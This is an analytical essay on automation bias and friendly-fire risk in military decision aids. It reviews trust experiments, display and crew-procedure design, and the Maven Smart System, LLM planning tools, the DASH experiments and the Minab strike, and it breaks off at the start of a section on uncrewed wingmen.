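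Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complicated to understand fully. This suggests designers should manage trust, but people's stated trust is a poor guide to their behaviour. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators' stated trust did not predict how they used automation, but that they complied with it more when their workload was high. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 drone operators a target-identification aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate, and found no reliable difference in trust between the groups. The most tired operators seemed to distinguish more sharply between the two aids, but with two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue, each group averaged fewer than four people.

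The West Point experiment measured behaviour directly. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when an AI recommended it, compared with 18 per cent for the public. The gap remained after adjustment for scores in the practice rounds, so the cadets' greater skill probably doesn't explain all of it. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

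Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make disuse by far the more common error. That figure is almost certainly too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, but 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce only about 524 rounds with AI advice. The count must therefore include nearly all of those rounds, including the ones where the AI agreed with the cadet's initial answer and keeping that answer was not disuse.

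### Average reliability and reliability today

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent in dust, and that one day in five is dusty. An unaided operator is right 85 per cent of the time in clear air and 75 per cent in dust. An operator who always follows the aid is right 86 per cent of the time, and one who always ignores it 83 per cent, so an operator who knows only these averages would sensibly follow it every day. But an operator who follows it only in clear air is right 91 per cent of the time.

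Buyers sometimes look for a single reliability figure above which an aid is worth having. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews put this threshold at 70 per cent, but calculated it across a wide variety of studies. The aid in the example is well above that threshold, yet it is useless one day in five.

Operators can rely on an aid more appropriately without fully understanding how it fails. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) tested 60 command-and-control teams, each with one person and two software agents whose failures followed a pattern. Even a minimal basis for knowing when the agents would fail improved people's reliance on them. A rule such as "don't believe it in dust" provides that basis and is simple enough for a tired soldier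 to remember.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether disclosure helps people using a simulated version of the rifle-mounted IFF sets described earlier, which return "friend" or "unknown". According to Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence research programme that included the work, they measured reliance by comparing each person's bias (c in signal detection theory) with the best possible bias for someone using that aid. A person more willing than this ideal to fire on an "unknown" relies on that response too much, and a person less willing relies on it too little.

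People had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief was only weakly related to reliance. Telling people the aid's true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately. In a companion experiment, changing how people switched the aid on and how it gave its answer affected their trust in it, but generally not their reliance on it.

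Which figure people are told matters a great deal. On Kogler's firing range, the weaker set gave "unknown" for ten threats and two friends, so a target marked "unknown" was an enemy 83 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of 900 friends and 100 enemies, it would be an enemy only 22 per cent of the time.

By the earlier formula, the best c on hearing "unknown" is about −1.3 on the range but 1.1 in the second setting. A soldier who kept the habit learned on the range would fire at about 280 of the 360 unidentified friends in the second setting, instead of about 17. The manufacturer can state that the aid identifies 60 per cent of friends, but only the unit's own staff can estimate how likely an "unknown" is to be a friend in a given week, because that depends on who is in the area.

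An aid's reliability may also change from one contact to the next, so operators need a display that shows its current reliability. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared several such displays. According to Bryant, a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell improved people's ability to tell friend from enemy. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined identity and reliability in a single symbol than when it showed them separately, perhaps because people under pressure don't look in two places.

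Changing the format of an aid's judgements is not a dependable remedy, however. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format in a similar task, and people depended on the aid no differently. Disclosing the right figure seems to matter more than how it is displayed.

### What to show, and when to ask

A bare label is quick to read, and a crew with ten seconds may have time for nothing else. But the operator can't see what the label is based on, for example that "hostile" rests mainly on a missing reply from an IFF set that has been failing all day. Long explanations give the reasons but are slow to read. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) consider explanations that people study offline a poor fit for time-critical work. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, explanations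 made people more likely to say yes without improving their judgement. The best compromise is probably a short, specific reason next to the label, such as "no IFF reply, closing", which a sceptical operator can check, with the image or radar return one touch away for contacts that leave time to look.

A confidence score lets a crew treat a doubtful contact differently from a clear one and a commander set a threshold in advance. But the score easily becomes a trigger to attack. If the rule is to attack anything above 80 per cent, operators will read the score as a yes-or-no label. Few people can use the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 in a few seconds, so two or three broad bands are probably enough. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes showing the uncertainty on a soldier's tablet map either as a written label or as a dot that shows details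 when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map clear, but people see the uncertainty only if they already suspect that they should look.

An aid that can return "unknown" avoids forced guesses and leaves hard cases to a person who may have information the software lacks. The drawback, as on Gettysburg, is that one word covers several situations. Separate symbols could distinguish "asked, no reply" from "could not ask" and "sources disagree". Each extra symbol takes time to learn, so a designer limited to one distinction might choose the one between silence from the contact and a fault in one's own equipment.

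A display of the data's age is most useful when it shows people where not to shoot. A general warning that the map was out of date did not help Bryant and Smith's volunteers. A map could instead show a circle around each friendly symbol that expands as fast as the unit can move. For a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour, the circle's radius would be about 110 metres after ten seconds and 670 metres after a minute. After five minutes the circles would cover most of a company's map, and soldiers would start to ignore them. Deleting old symbols would be worse, because ground would look empty when friendly units might still be there.

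Fault warnings also create clutter. If a warning appears on a contact only when someone selects that contact as a target, operators see it only when it bears on a decision.

Finally, the designer can ask for the operator's judgement before or after showing the machine's. Kahn and colleagues had people answer first. This order gives the crew two opinions that are at least partly independent and makes a disagreement visible, but it takes time, and people may defend an answer once they have given it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that answering first reduces automation bias. In a crew of two, one person could read the aid's label while the other judges the contact without seeing it. That keeps the opinions separate and adds almost no delay, though it needs a spare person and a second screen.

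### Misleading scores in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested confidence scores in a realistic F-16 cockpit simulator. Their 28 participants, 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience, used a tablet to direct four simulated uncrewed aircraft to find and destroy enemy air defences. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar contacts, some real targets and some decoys.

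The tablet combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor readings into one score from 0 to 100 per cent for each contact, and participants were told to treat any score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. Each participant flew four missions. The scores were right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third they went from wrong to right, and in the fourth from right to wrong. (The paper's text and its table of missions differ on the order of right and wrong scores in two missions. This account follows the text, which fits the results much better.) Participants could also open the individual sensor readings to check the combined score.

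Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during each mission. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good scores and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones. They also followed more recommendations and classified more contacts correctly in the missions that began well, and both effects were large.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchors trust, and that a later change does not shift it much. If so, the danger lies in missions where the aid starts well and then fails. The evidence for anchoring is only suggestive, because the missions that began well also had more correct scores in total, and finding no difference among 28 people is weak evidence that there is none.

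The experiment also made it unusually easy to learn that the aid was wrong. After each decision, the tablet showed participants whether they had destroyed a real target or a decoy, whereas a pilot in combat may not find out for hours. The paper does not report how often participants opened the sensor readings, so it is unclear whether they used the evidence when they had it. Every contact was an enemy emitter or a decoy, so participants could not attack friendly forces.

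The trust ratings participants gave in flight did not correlate significantly with performance. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission correlated moderately with accuracy (0.41) and with following recommendations (0.48), but by then participants knew how the mission had gone. Pilots scored higher than non-pilots on a general measure of willingness to trust technology, but they were also 17 years older on average, so age may explain the difference.

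### When an aid gets worse without warning

An aid can become less reliable without any component reporting a fault, for example because the enemy has repainted its vehicles. Operators can then detect the decline only from the aid's mistakes. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how large a decline must be for people to notice it. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. After a training phase, usually of 60 screens, they inspected 100 more, checked the aid's answers, and pressed a button if they thought its reliability had fallen. In each of 12 scenarios, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points.

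The table gives the fall needed for an even chance that a person had pressed the button.

| Screens inspected | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for 20 screens are extrapolations, since no real decline exceeded ten points. Tan and colleagues infer that a good record makes people dismiss early errors as bad luck, so a decline has to be larger before they report it.

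The same results can be read more favourably. Their model implies that, by the end of 100 screens, a typical person would have reported a failure that had not happened 31 per cent of the time with the weaker aid and 9 per cent with the better one. After a real five-point fall in accuracy, they would have reported a failure 68 and 55 per cent of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for the weaker aid and 1.5 for the better one, so people were better at spotting a decline in the better aid but wanted more evidence before reporting it. One would expect a decline in the better aid to be easier to spot, because a five-point fall increases the errors of a 90 per cent accurate aid by half and those of a 75 per cent accurate aid by only a fifth.

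The serious problem is that operators see too few trials to tell whether an aid's reliability has changed. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time will make four or more errors in 20 contacts about 13 per cent of the time by chance, and four is the number to expect if its reliability has dropped to 80 per cent. Operators cannot solve this by being more vigilant. The participants could also check every screen, whereas a missile crew may face a handful of doubtful contacts in a whole war and never learn the truth about some of them. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports similar trouble among people who watched a simulated robot sort objects in virtual reality.

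Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that operators can see a pattern in scattered errors. Producing that summary in combat requires someone to supply the correct identifications. A ship could run its classifier on its own aircraft as they depart and return, when it already knows their identity from other sources, and count how often the software fails to recognise them. This would reveal within days if the software began labelling more friendly aircraft as hostile, but it would not show how often the software misses hostile ones.

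### Training and crew procedure

Bryant divides combat identification into preparation, monitoring, action and learning from the result. He notes that the technical aids of the time supported only monitoring and, to a lesser extent, action. His programme's analysis had found that knowledge gained in preparation was one of the main contributors to success.

Preparation can also do harm. In one of the programme's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after a briefing that warned of a general threat. The warning made them slightly more likely to mistake friends and neutrals for enemies, and did not significantly improve their accuracy with real enemies. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argue that training should counter such expectations while trainees are anxious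 and short of sleep, since both conditions strengthen them. In practice, that means exercises in which a contact that trainees expect to be a missile is sometimes a friendly aircraft returning to base.

Crews should also practise with an aid that works well at first and then fails partway through an exercise, and instructors should tell them afterwards when it failed and what signs showed it. The exercises also need plenty of runs in which the aid doesn't fail, because a crew that meets a failure every time will learn to ignore the aid, replacing automation bias with disuse. It also helps to tie the failures to conditions the crew can recognise, such as dust or a restarted IFF set, because crews can use that knowledge on their first real contact.

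At a change of watch, the people going off duty should list the faults and explain how each one affects the display, for example, "IFF has restarted five times tonight, so 'unknown' means nothing until we have tested it." The incoming operator can repeat this back. On Gettysburg, this would have taken less than a minute.

A duty to challenge means that a named person must speak up if the evidence doesn't support the label, regardless of the rank of the person about to fire. A general invitation to speak up is weaker, because each person can assume that somebody else has checked. The challenger needs a set question, such as "What shows that it isn't ours?", because a junior sailor will find it easier to ask a required question than to tell the captain he is wrong. There is little direct evidence that such a duty prevents friendly fire. The nearest experiment may be *Team Combat Identification*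 (Baker, Keebler and colleagues, 2021), in which pairs of people had to tell friendly from enemy forces. It examined the effects of disagreement, gender and spatial skill.

Crews need to rehearse the cease-fire call because it has to work in seconds. Everyone should know the exact words and the radio circuit, anyone who recognises a friend should be free to make the call, and the shooter should stop first and ask why afterwards. A mistaken call could let a real missile through. Crews can limit that risk by also practising how to resume fire, and by timing both the stop and the restart.

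### Finding the time

Most of these checks should be done when the crew is not under immediate threat. Some can't be, and a crew with only a minute to save itself has no time to discuss them.

| Check | When to make it | Delay during an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Query a known friend to confirm that IFF works | Start of each watch and after every restart | None |
| Explain current faults and what they do to the display | Handover | None |
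| Set the threshold for firing and name the challenger | Before the mission | None |
| List the friendly aircraft still in the air | At every launch and landing | A glance |
| Get a second person's judgement without the aid | While the first person reads the label | Little or none |
| Send a final IFF query | Just before firing | A second or so |
| Ask the carrier or headquarters | When an answer could change the decision | Ten seconds or more |

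Only the last two add a separate step to the engagement, and that step may not delay the shot. In Kogler's study, soldiers fired as quickly with the aid as without it.

An aid can also show how long the crew can wait before firing. If a contact is 20 nautical miles away and the ship must fire before it comes within five, the crew has three minutes at a contact speed of 300 knots and 90 seconds at 600. A crew that sees only "incoming" may feel it has no reason to call the carrier, but seeing three minutes on a clock gives it one. The clock has to leave time for a second shot in case the first misses, and it will be wrong if the contact speeds up. If the clock shows ten seconds, the crew should skip the call and rely on what it checked beforehand.

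## Using software-only aids in command posts

The staff of a command post, the tent or building from which a headquarters runs its units, usually have more time than a missile crew, which may have a minute to deal with one contact. But they handle many contacts at once and see none of them directly, so they depend on reports, and increasingly on software that sorts the reports and suggests what to do.

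### From a report to an order

Suppose an infantry company is taking fire from a farm and asks its brigade headquarters for an air strike. The company sends its own position and the farm's. Around the same time, a drone films vehicles behind the farm, and an allied unit reports that it has moved up to a nearby crossroads.

Software at the headquarters merges the reports by matching those that seem to describe the same thing. If it matches the vehicles in the video to the allied unit, the staff will see that there are friendly troops behind the farm. If it matches them to the company's report, the staff will see them as further evidence that the farm is full of enemies.

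The software then ranks the farm against other targets and proposes an aircraft and a bomb. It compares the aiming point with the known positions of friendly units and a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools. An officer approves or rejects the strike. If the officer approves it, the order goes out and somebody watches the result.

| Step | How it could prevent friendly fire | How it could cause it |
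|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive | The company sends its own position along with the target's | Somebody swaps two digits, or sends the company's position as the target |
| Software merges the reports | It matches an unexplained vehicle to a friendly unit | It matches a friendly vehicle to a report of an enemy |
| Software proposes and ranks targets | It marks a target that rests on a single old report | It presents last night's enemy position as a current one |
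| Software proposes a weapon | It offers a smaller bomb because friends are close | It offers whatever can arrive first, with a blast that reaches them |
| Software checks friendly positions and protected sites | It warns that a patrol is 300 metres from the farm | It shows "clear" because the patrol has no tracker |
| Staff approve or reject | An officer calls the neighbouring unit | An officer approves the fortieth request of the shift without looking |
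| The order goes out and staff watch the result | Somebody recognises a friend on the video and stops the attack | The farm stays on the list after friendly troops have taken it |

The check against friendly positions is the only step designed specifically to protect friendly forces, and it doesn't need AI. The software measures the distance from the aiming point to each friendly unit and compares it with the distance at which the bomb is dangerous. Like any tracking map, it misses units that aren't on its list. "No tracked unit within 800 metres, two units in this area silent for 20 minutes" would therefore be a more accurate message than "clear".

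The check also goes out of date as units move, but running it again just before the aircraft releases the bomb costs almost nothing.

### Maven Smart System

The best-known software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The user then selects the target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, orders the strike and watches the effect, all on the same screen.

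Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that staff used to work in eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Joining the systems removes one source of friendly fire, because staff no longer retype coordinates and so can't mistype them. It also puts friendly forces on the map that planners use to choose targets. But the separate systems sometimes disagreed, which could alert somebody to a mistake. Once the software has merged everything into one symbol, the user may never learn that two sources conflicted.

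According to CSIS, Maven lets the user compare ways to hit a target by time to strike, distance and fuel. That list does not include distance from friendly troops. The interface does show the troops, but it is unclear whether the software accounts for them when it ranks the options or whether the user has to notice them.

#### What it has done

The published evidence is mostly about volume. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley told a conference Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's best targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

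CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. This may be true, but CSIS gives no error rate to support it. A targeting cell that works as fast as a famous earlier one might make fewer mistakes or many more.

#### Where it stands in late 2026

Maven is now in common use. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licences on 1 October. *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in late November that the Coast Guard was pursuing it too. NATO allies also use it.

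In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes the memo, in which Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. If the Pentagon publishes some of the test results, they would be more useful for judging the risk of friendly fire than any count of targets struck.

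When DefenseScoop asked about the transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged the office to give the public more information, as it had done under its old name. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (Vincent) reports that some sources questioned Maven's early impact when the Pentagon appointed a new director in mid-2026 to push the system further into command and control.

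### Planning tools built on language models

Maven also contains large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. CSIS lists three Palantir tools that use them. Maven Threads works on documents users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on the organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build their own functions and release them to others. A former chief technology officer for Maven said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of image detections.

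A language model can probably help most to prevent friendly fire by reading incoming messages. A brigade may receive hundreds overnight, and the only mention of an allied unit at a crossroads could be on page three of a supply report. People often miss such details, but a model can read every message and alert an officer to them.

The danger is that an assistant can give a fluent answer without evidence to support it. Suppose an officer asks whether there are friendly forces near the farm, and the assistant answers that there are none within two kilometres. It may have checked current positions, or it may have searched the uploaded messages and answered "none" because they didn't mention a friendly unit. The answer would read the same in either case. An officer who sees a symbol on a map can at least ask how old it is, but a well-written sentence gives less indication that anything needs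 checking.

Software designers can limit this in two ways. They can make the assistant link each factual sentence to its source message, so that unlinked sentences stand out. They can also have ordinary code measure the distance to friendly units, so that the language model only passes on the result. Functions that users build themselves are harder to control. A captain might write a useful one for a desert exercise, and another unit might copy it a year later without knowing what it leaves out.

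It is also unclear which language model Maven's users will have. Anthropic's Claude was the first on the classified networks. In 2026 the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model. Trump told federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would be available in Maven. A new model can make different mistakes even if the interface stays the same, so a unit that has learned when to doubt the old model has to learn this again for the new one.

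### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software of this kind with people doing the same work unaided. In 2025 it ran three events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It held them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and foreign officers could attend. The first event, which lasted two weeks in April, brought together military operators, company engineers and the Air Force's own programmers, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

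The software's task grew with each event. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that in the first it worked out which actions against a target, or in support of a friendly unit, were possible, permissible and desirable. In the second it matched weapons to targets. In the third it proposed whole courses of action, which could include long-range strikes, jamming, cyber operations and detours around bad weather. Six company teams and one military team wrote software for the third event, and Canadian and British officers sat alongside the Americans as operators. (SIGNAL Media dates the last two events to September and December, while a U.S. Air Force photo caption puts the third in September.)

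An organiser of the first event told AFCEA that average decision time fell seven-fold when people had the software, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Henley describes the second event, in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The organisers of both events described the software's error rate as "on par" with human error, which is impressive for programs written in a week or two.

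Equal error rates are less reassuring when the software produces far more solutions than a human team. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 5 per cent were wrong (an invented figure), each problem would have 15 wrong solutions. A human team producing a thirtieth as many would offer ten per problem, with an average of 0.5 wrong ones. The difference matters only if somebody picks a wrong solution. Nobody can read 300 solutions in the three minutes available for each problem, so in practice the crew would choose from the top few, and the error rate among those is the one that matters.

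The error figures are also for the software alone. Judging its effect on friendly fire would require knowing how many wrong answers the crew approved, compared with how many a crew without software would have produced and approved. SIGNAL Media doesn't report that comparison or mention friendly fire. An "error" could be anything from wasting fuel to sending a jet through an area where a friendly battery is firing.

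Colonel John Ohlund of the Air Force, who directed the experiments, calls a person "on the loop" when the computer prioritises and recommends and the person makes the final decisions. Under the more usual definition, that person is "in the loop", so an officer who hears that the Air Force is moving people onto the loop could wrongly think that the software will fire unless somebody stops it.

### How software goes wrong

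#### Wrong positions

A small mistake in a coordinate is often more dangerous than a large one because it is harder to notice. An eight-figure grid reference gives a position to the nearest ten metres, with four figures for how far east it is and four for how far north. If a clerk types 4152 instead of 4512, the aiming point moves 3.6 kilometres, and somebody will probably question a strike on an empty field. If the clerk types 4521, it moves only 90 metres, which may put it on the company that asked for help.

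Equipment can cause this sort of mistake without any typing. In December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in a GPS device while calling in a strike. According to press reports at the time, the device came back on showing its own position, the controller passed that position to a bomber, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. Software at a headquarters could stop this particular error with one rule that rejects any request whose target is at the requester's own position.

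Linked systems have fewer typing errors, but a wrong coordinate can pass from the first report to the aircraft without anyone reading it aloud, a slow step that occasionally saved someone's life.

#### One mistake, many users

Suppose ten headquarters each keep their own map, and each has a 1 per cent chance of plotting a certain friendly unit as an enemy. If they instead share one map with the same chance of error, the average number of headquarters with the wrong symbol is still 0.1. But an error on the shared map misleads all ten at once, so only the unit itself could object, whereas an error on separate maps usually affects just one headquarters and the other nine could object.

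A shared map should still be the better choice in most cases, because the staff can put more work into one map than into each of ten, and a correction reaches everyone at once. The unit at risk needs a way to make corrections. A company commander who can see how the company appears on the brigade's map has a strong reason to check it.

Shared data can also create false confirmation. For example, one headquarters sees an enemy symbol on the map and mentions it in a report, and the software then counts the report as a second sighting, even though the report was based on the symbol.

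#### Approval as routine

The person who approves a strike is supposed to catch any errors the earlier steps missed. Suppose two proposals in 1,000 would endanger friendly troops, and an officer reviews 40 a day. The officer will see a dangerous one about every 12 days and will be right to approve nearly all the others. Automation bias develops under these conditions, even in diligent officers.

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is easy to understand from the Iran figures, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long staff considered each target, because many people shared the work and staff had prepared many of the fixed targets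 long before the war. It better indicates the pressure on staff who review targets that turn up during the day.

### The school at Minab

The most closely examined targeting failure of that war killed civilians rather than friendly troops, but it began with an out-of-date target record, which can also lead to friendly fire.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 170.

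Accounts of the target data are fairly consistent, but they rest on press reports of an unpublished inquiry. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts, and that the strike relied on outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency and labelled the school as a military site, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. Staff apparently did not check it well enough against newer images, which the reports attribute to the fast pace early in the war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the systems involved did not share data.

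AI's part is much less clear. Klare reports that, according to officials, the military used Maven in the campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. This shows that the software was used during the war, but not what it contributed to this strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts and an old target list. They thought the compound around the school had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. Most of these sources were unnamed, and they spoke less than three weeks after the strike.

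Press accounts also disagree about what the language model did. The Decoder relays reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October. Until it does, Minab is not proof that AI chose a school or that AI had no role.

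The bad record matters whether a person or software read it. Software that ranks targets from a database treats a wrong entry the same way as a right one. The battlefield equivalent is a bunker that the database still lists as an enemy position a day after allied troops captured it. A check against a list of protected sites wouldn't have helped if the school was missing from the list, just as a check against friendly positions doesn't help a patrol without a tracker.

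Software might also have caught the mistake. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that business listings mentioned the school. Software is good at comparing old images with new ones and searching public records, and a headquarters could run both checks on every entry in its database when it isn't fighting. Someone with the authority to remove a target would still have to read the warnings.

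### More checks or more strikes

Software that speeds up staff work can lower the risk in each engagement and still lead to more friendly fire, because the expected number of incidents is the error rate multiplied by the number of engagements. For example, a force that makes two errors per 1,000 engagements can expect two incidents over 1,000 engagements. If a new aid halves the error rate but the force carries out 3,000 engagements, it can expect three.

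| Engagements | Errors per 1,000 | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

A force that increases its number of engagements has to cut its error rate by the same factor to keep the number of incidents from rising. At three times the pace, it has to cut the rate by two-thirds. At ten times the pace, as on the first day in Iran, it has to cut the rate by 90 per cent, which few safety measures achieve.

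The same aid looks much better if the number of targets is fixed. Suppose the enemy has 3,000 targets that the force will have to hit. The old method would produce six friendly fire incidents, and the new one would produce three. How much the aid helps therefore depends on whether a faster staff finishes the same list sooner or works through a longer one.

#### The case that speed leaves time for checks

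Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work on a target includes less than two minutes of analysis. If software cuts the collecting to five minutes, staff could spend ten minutes on analysis, including a call to the neighbouring unit, and still finish in a quarter of the time.

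Speed also gives position data less time to go out of date. DefenseScoop reports that Maven has cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes or less. A friendly unit can't go far in five minutes, so a position that was right when the staff checked it is more likely to still be right when the bomb lands. This is the more convincing half of the case because the benefit doesn't depend on anybody choosing to be careful.

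Missile supply also limits strikes, so a force that is short of missiles can't use all the time it saves to fire more of them. Stanley asked the same conference whether the American supply chain could sustain a pace of 13,000 targets in 38 days for months or years.

#### The case that commanders will strike more

Commanders face an enemy who is also trying to act quickly, and they have good reasons to use the time software saves for more attacks. When officials praise Maven in public, they talk about the number of targets struck. If the reports about Minab are right, staff were too rushed in the first days of the war to check old data properly, even though they had the fastest targeting software the United States had ever used.

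An army can also use these aids to reduce staff. The 18th Airborne Corps did its work with about 20 staff where an earlier cell had 2,000. This is far more efficient, but it leaves fewer people who might happen to know that an allied unit has moved to a crossroads.

On the published evidence, the second case is stronger for the opening days of a major war, when the target list is long and weapons are still plentiful. The first is more plausible later in the war, or in a small operation where a headquarters handles a few requests a day.

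A commander could reasonably choose to go faster even if it causes more friendly fire. In the example, the force suffers one extra incident but attacks 2,000 more targets, some of which would otherwise have killed its soldiers. The commander should know about this trade-off, which a supplier leaves out by advertising only that the error rate is halved.

Applying any of these rates to the 13,000 targets in Iran would be a mistake. Klare describes an air and missile campaign, and a missile that lands deep in enemy territory is unlikely to hit Americans. The known friendly-fire losses of that war were aircraft. An army fighting at close quarters has friendly troops near most of its targets, so a rate measured in one kind of fighting is of little use for estimating the rate in the other.

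A commander could not tell whether faster targeting leads to more friendly fire by counting incidents in one campaign. If the slower force averages two incidents per campaign and the faster one three, the faster force will still have two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time by chance. A headquarters would learn more from its own records of how long staff spent on each target, how often they rejected one, and how often they did so because friendly troops were too close. If the time per target falls every week and nobody has rejected a target for a month, the staff are using the saved time for more strikes.

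## Working alongside uncrewed aircraft and ground robots

Armies use uncrewed aircraft and ground robots for jobs that are dull or likely to get a crew killed. These machines scout ahead, carry supplies, jam radars, draw fire and shoot down enemy drones, and some carry weapons. The friendly-fire risk depends on the job. A supply robot can't attack anyone, though its own side may still shoot at it. A scout can get friendly troops killed by reporting the wrong position. A decoy that imitates a fighter on radar can fool friendly operators as well as enemy ones.

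### Uncrewed wingmen in late 2026

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It has chosen two models, Anduril's Fury (FQ-44A) and General Atomics' Vengeance (FQ-42A). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the service ordered both in June 2026 and expects at least 150 by the end of the decade. They are meant to fly themselves and to strike, scout and jam with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany. According to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the first fleet's main mission will be air-to-air combat. Any friendly aircraft it mistook for hostile would therefore mostly be crewed.

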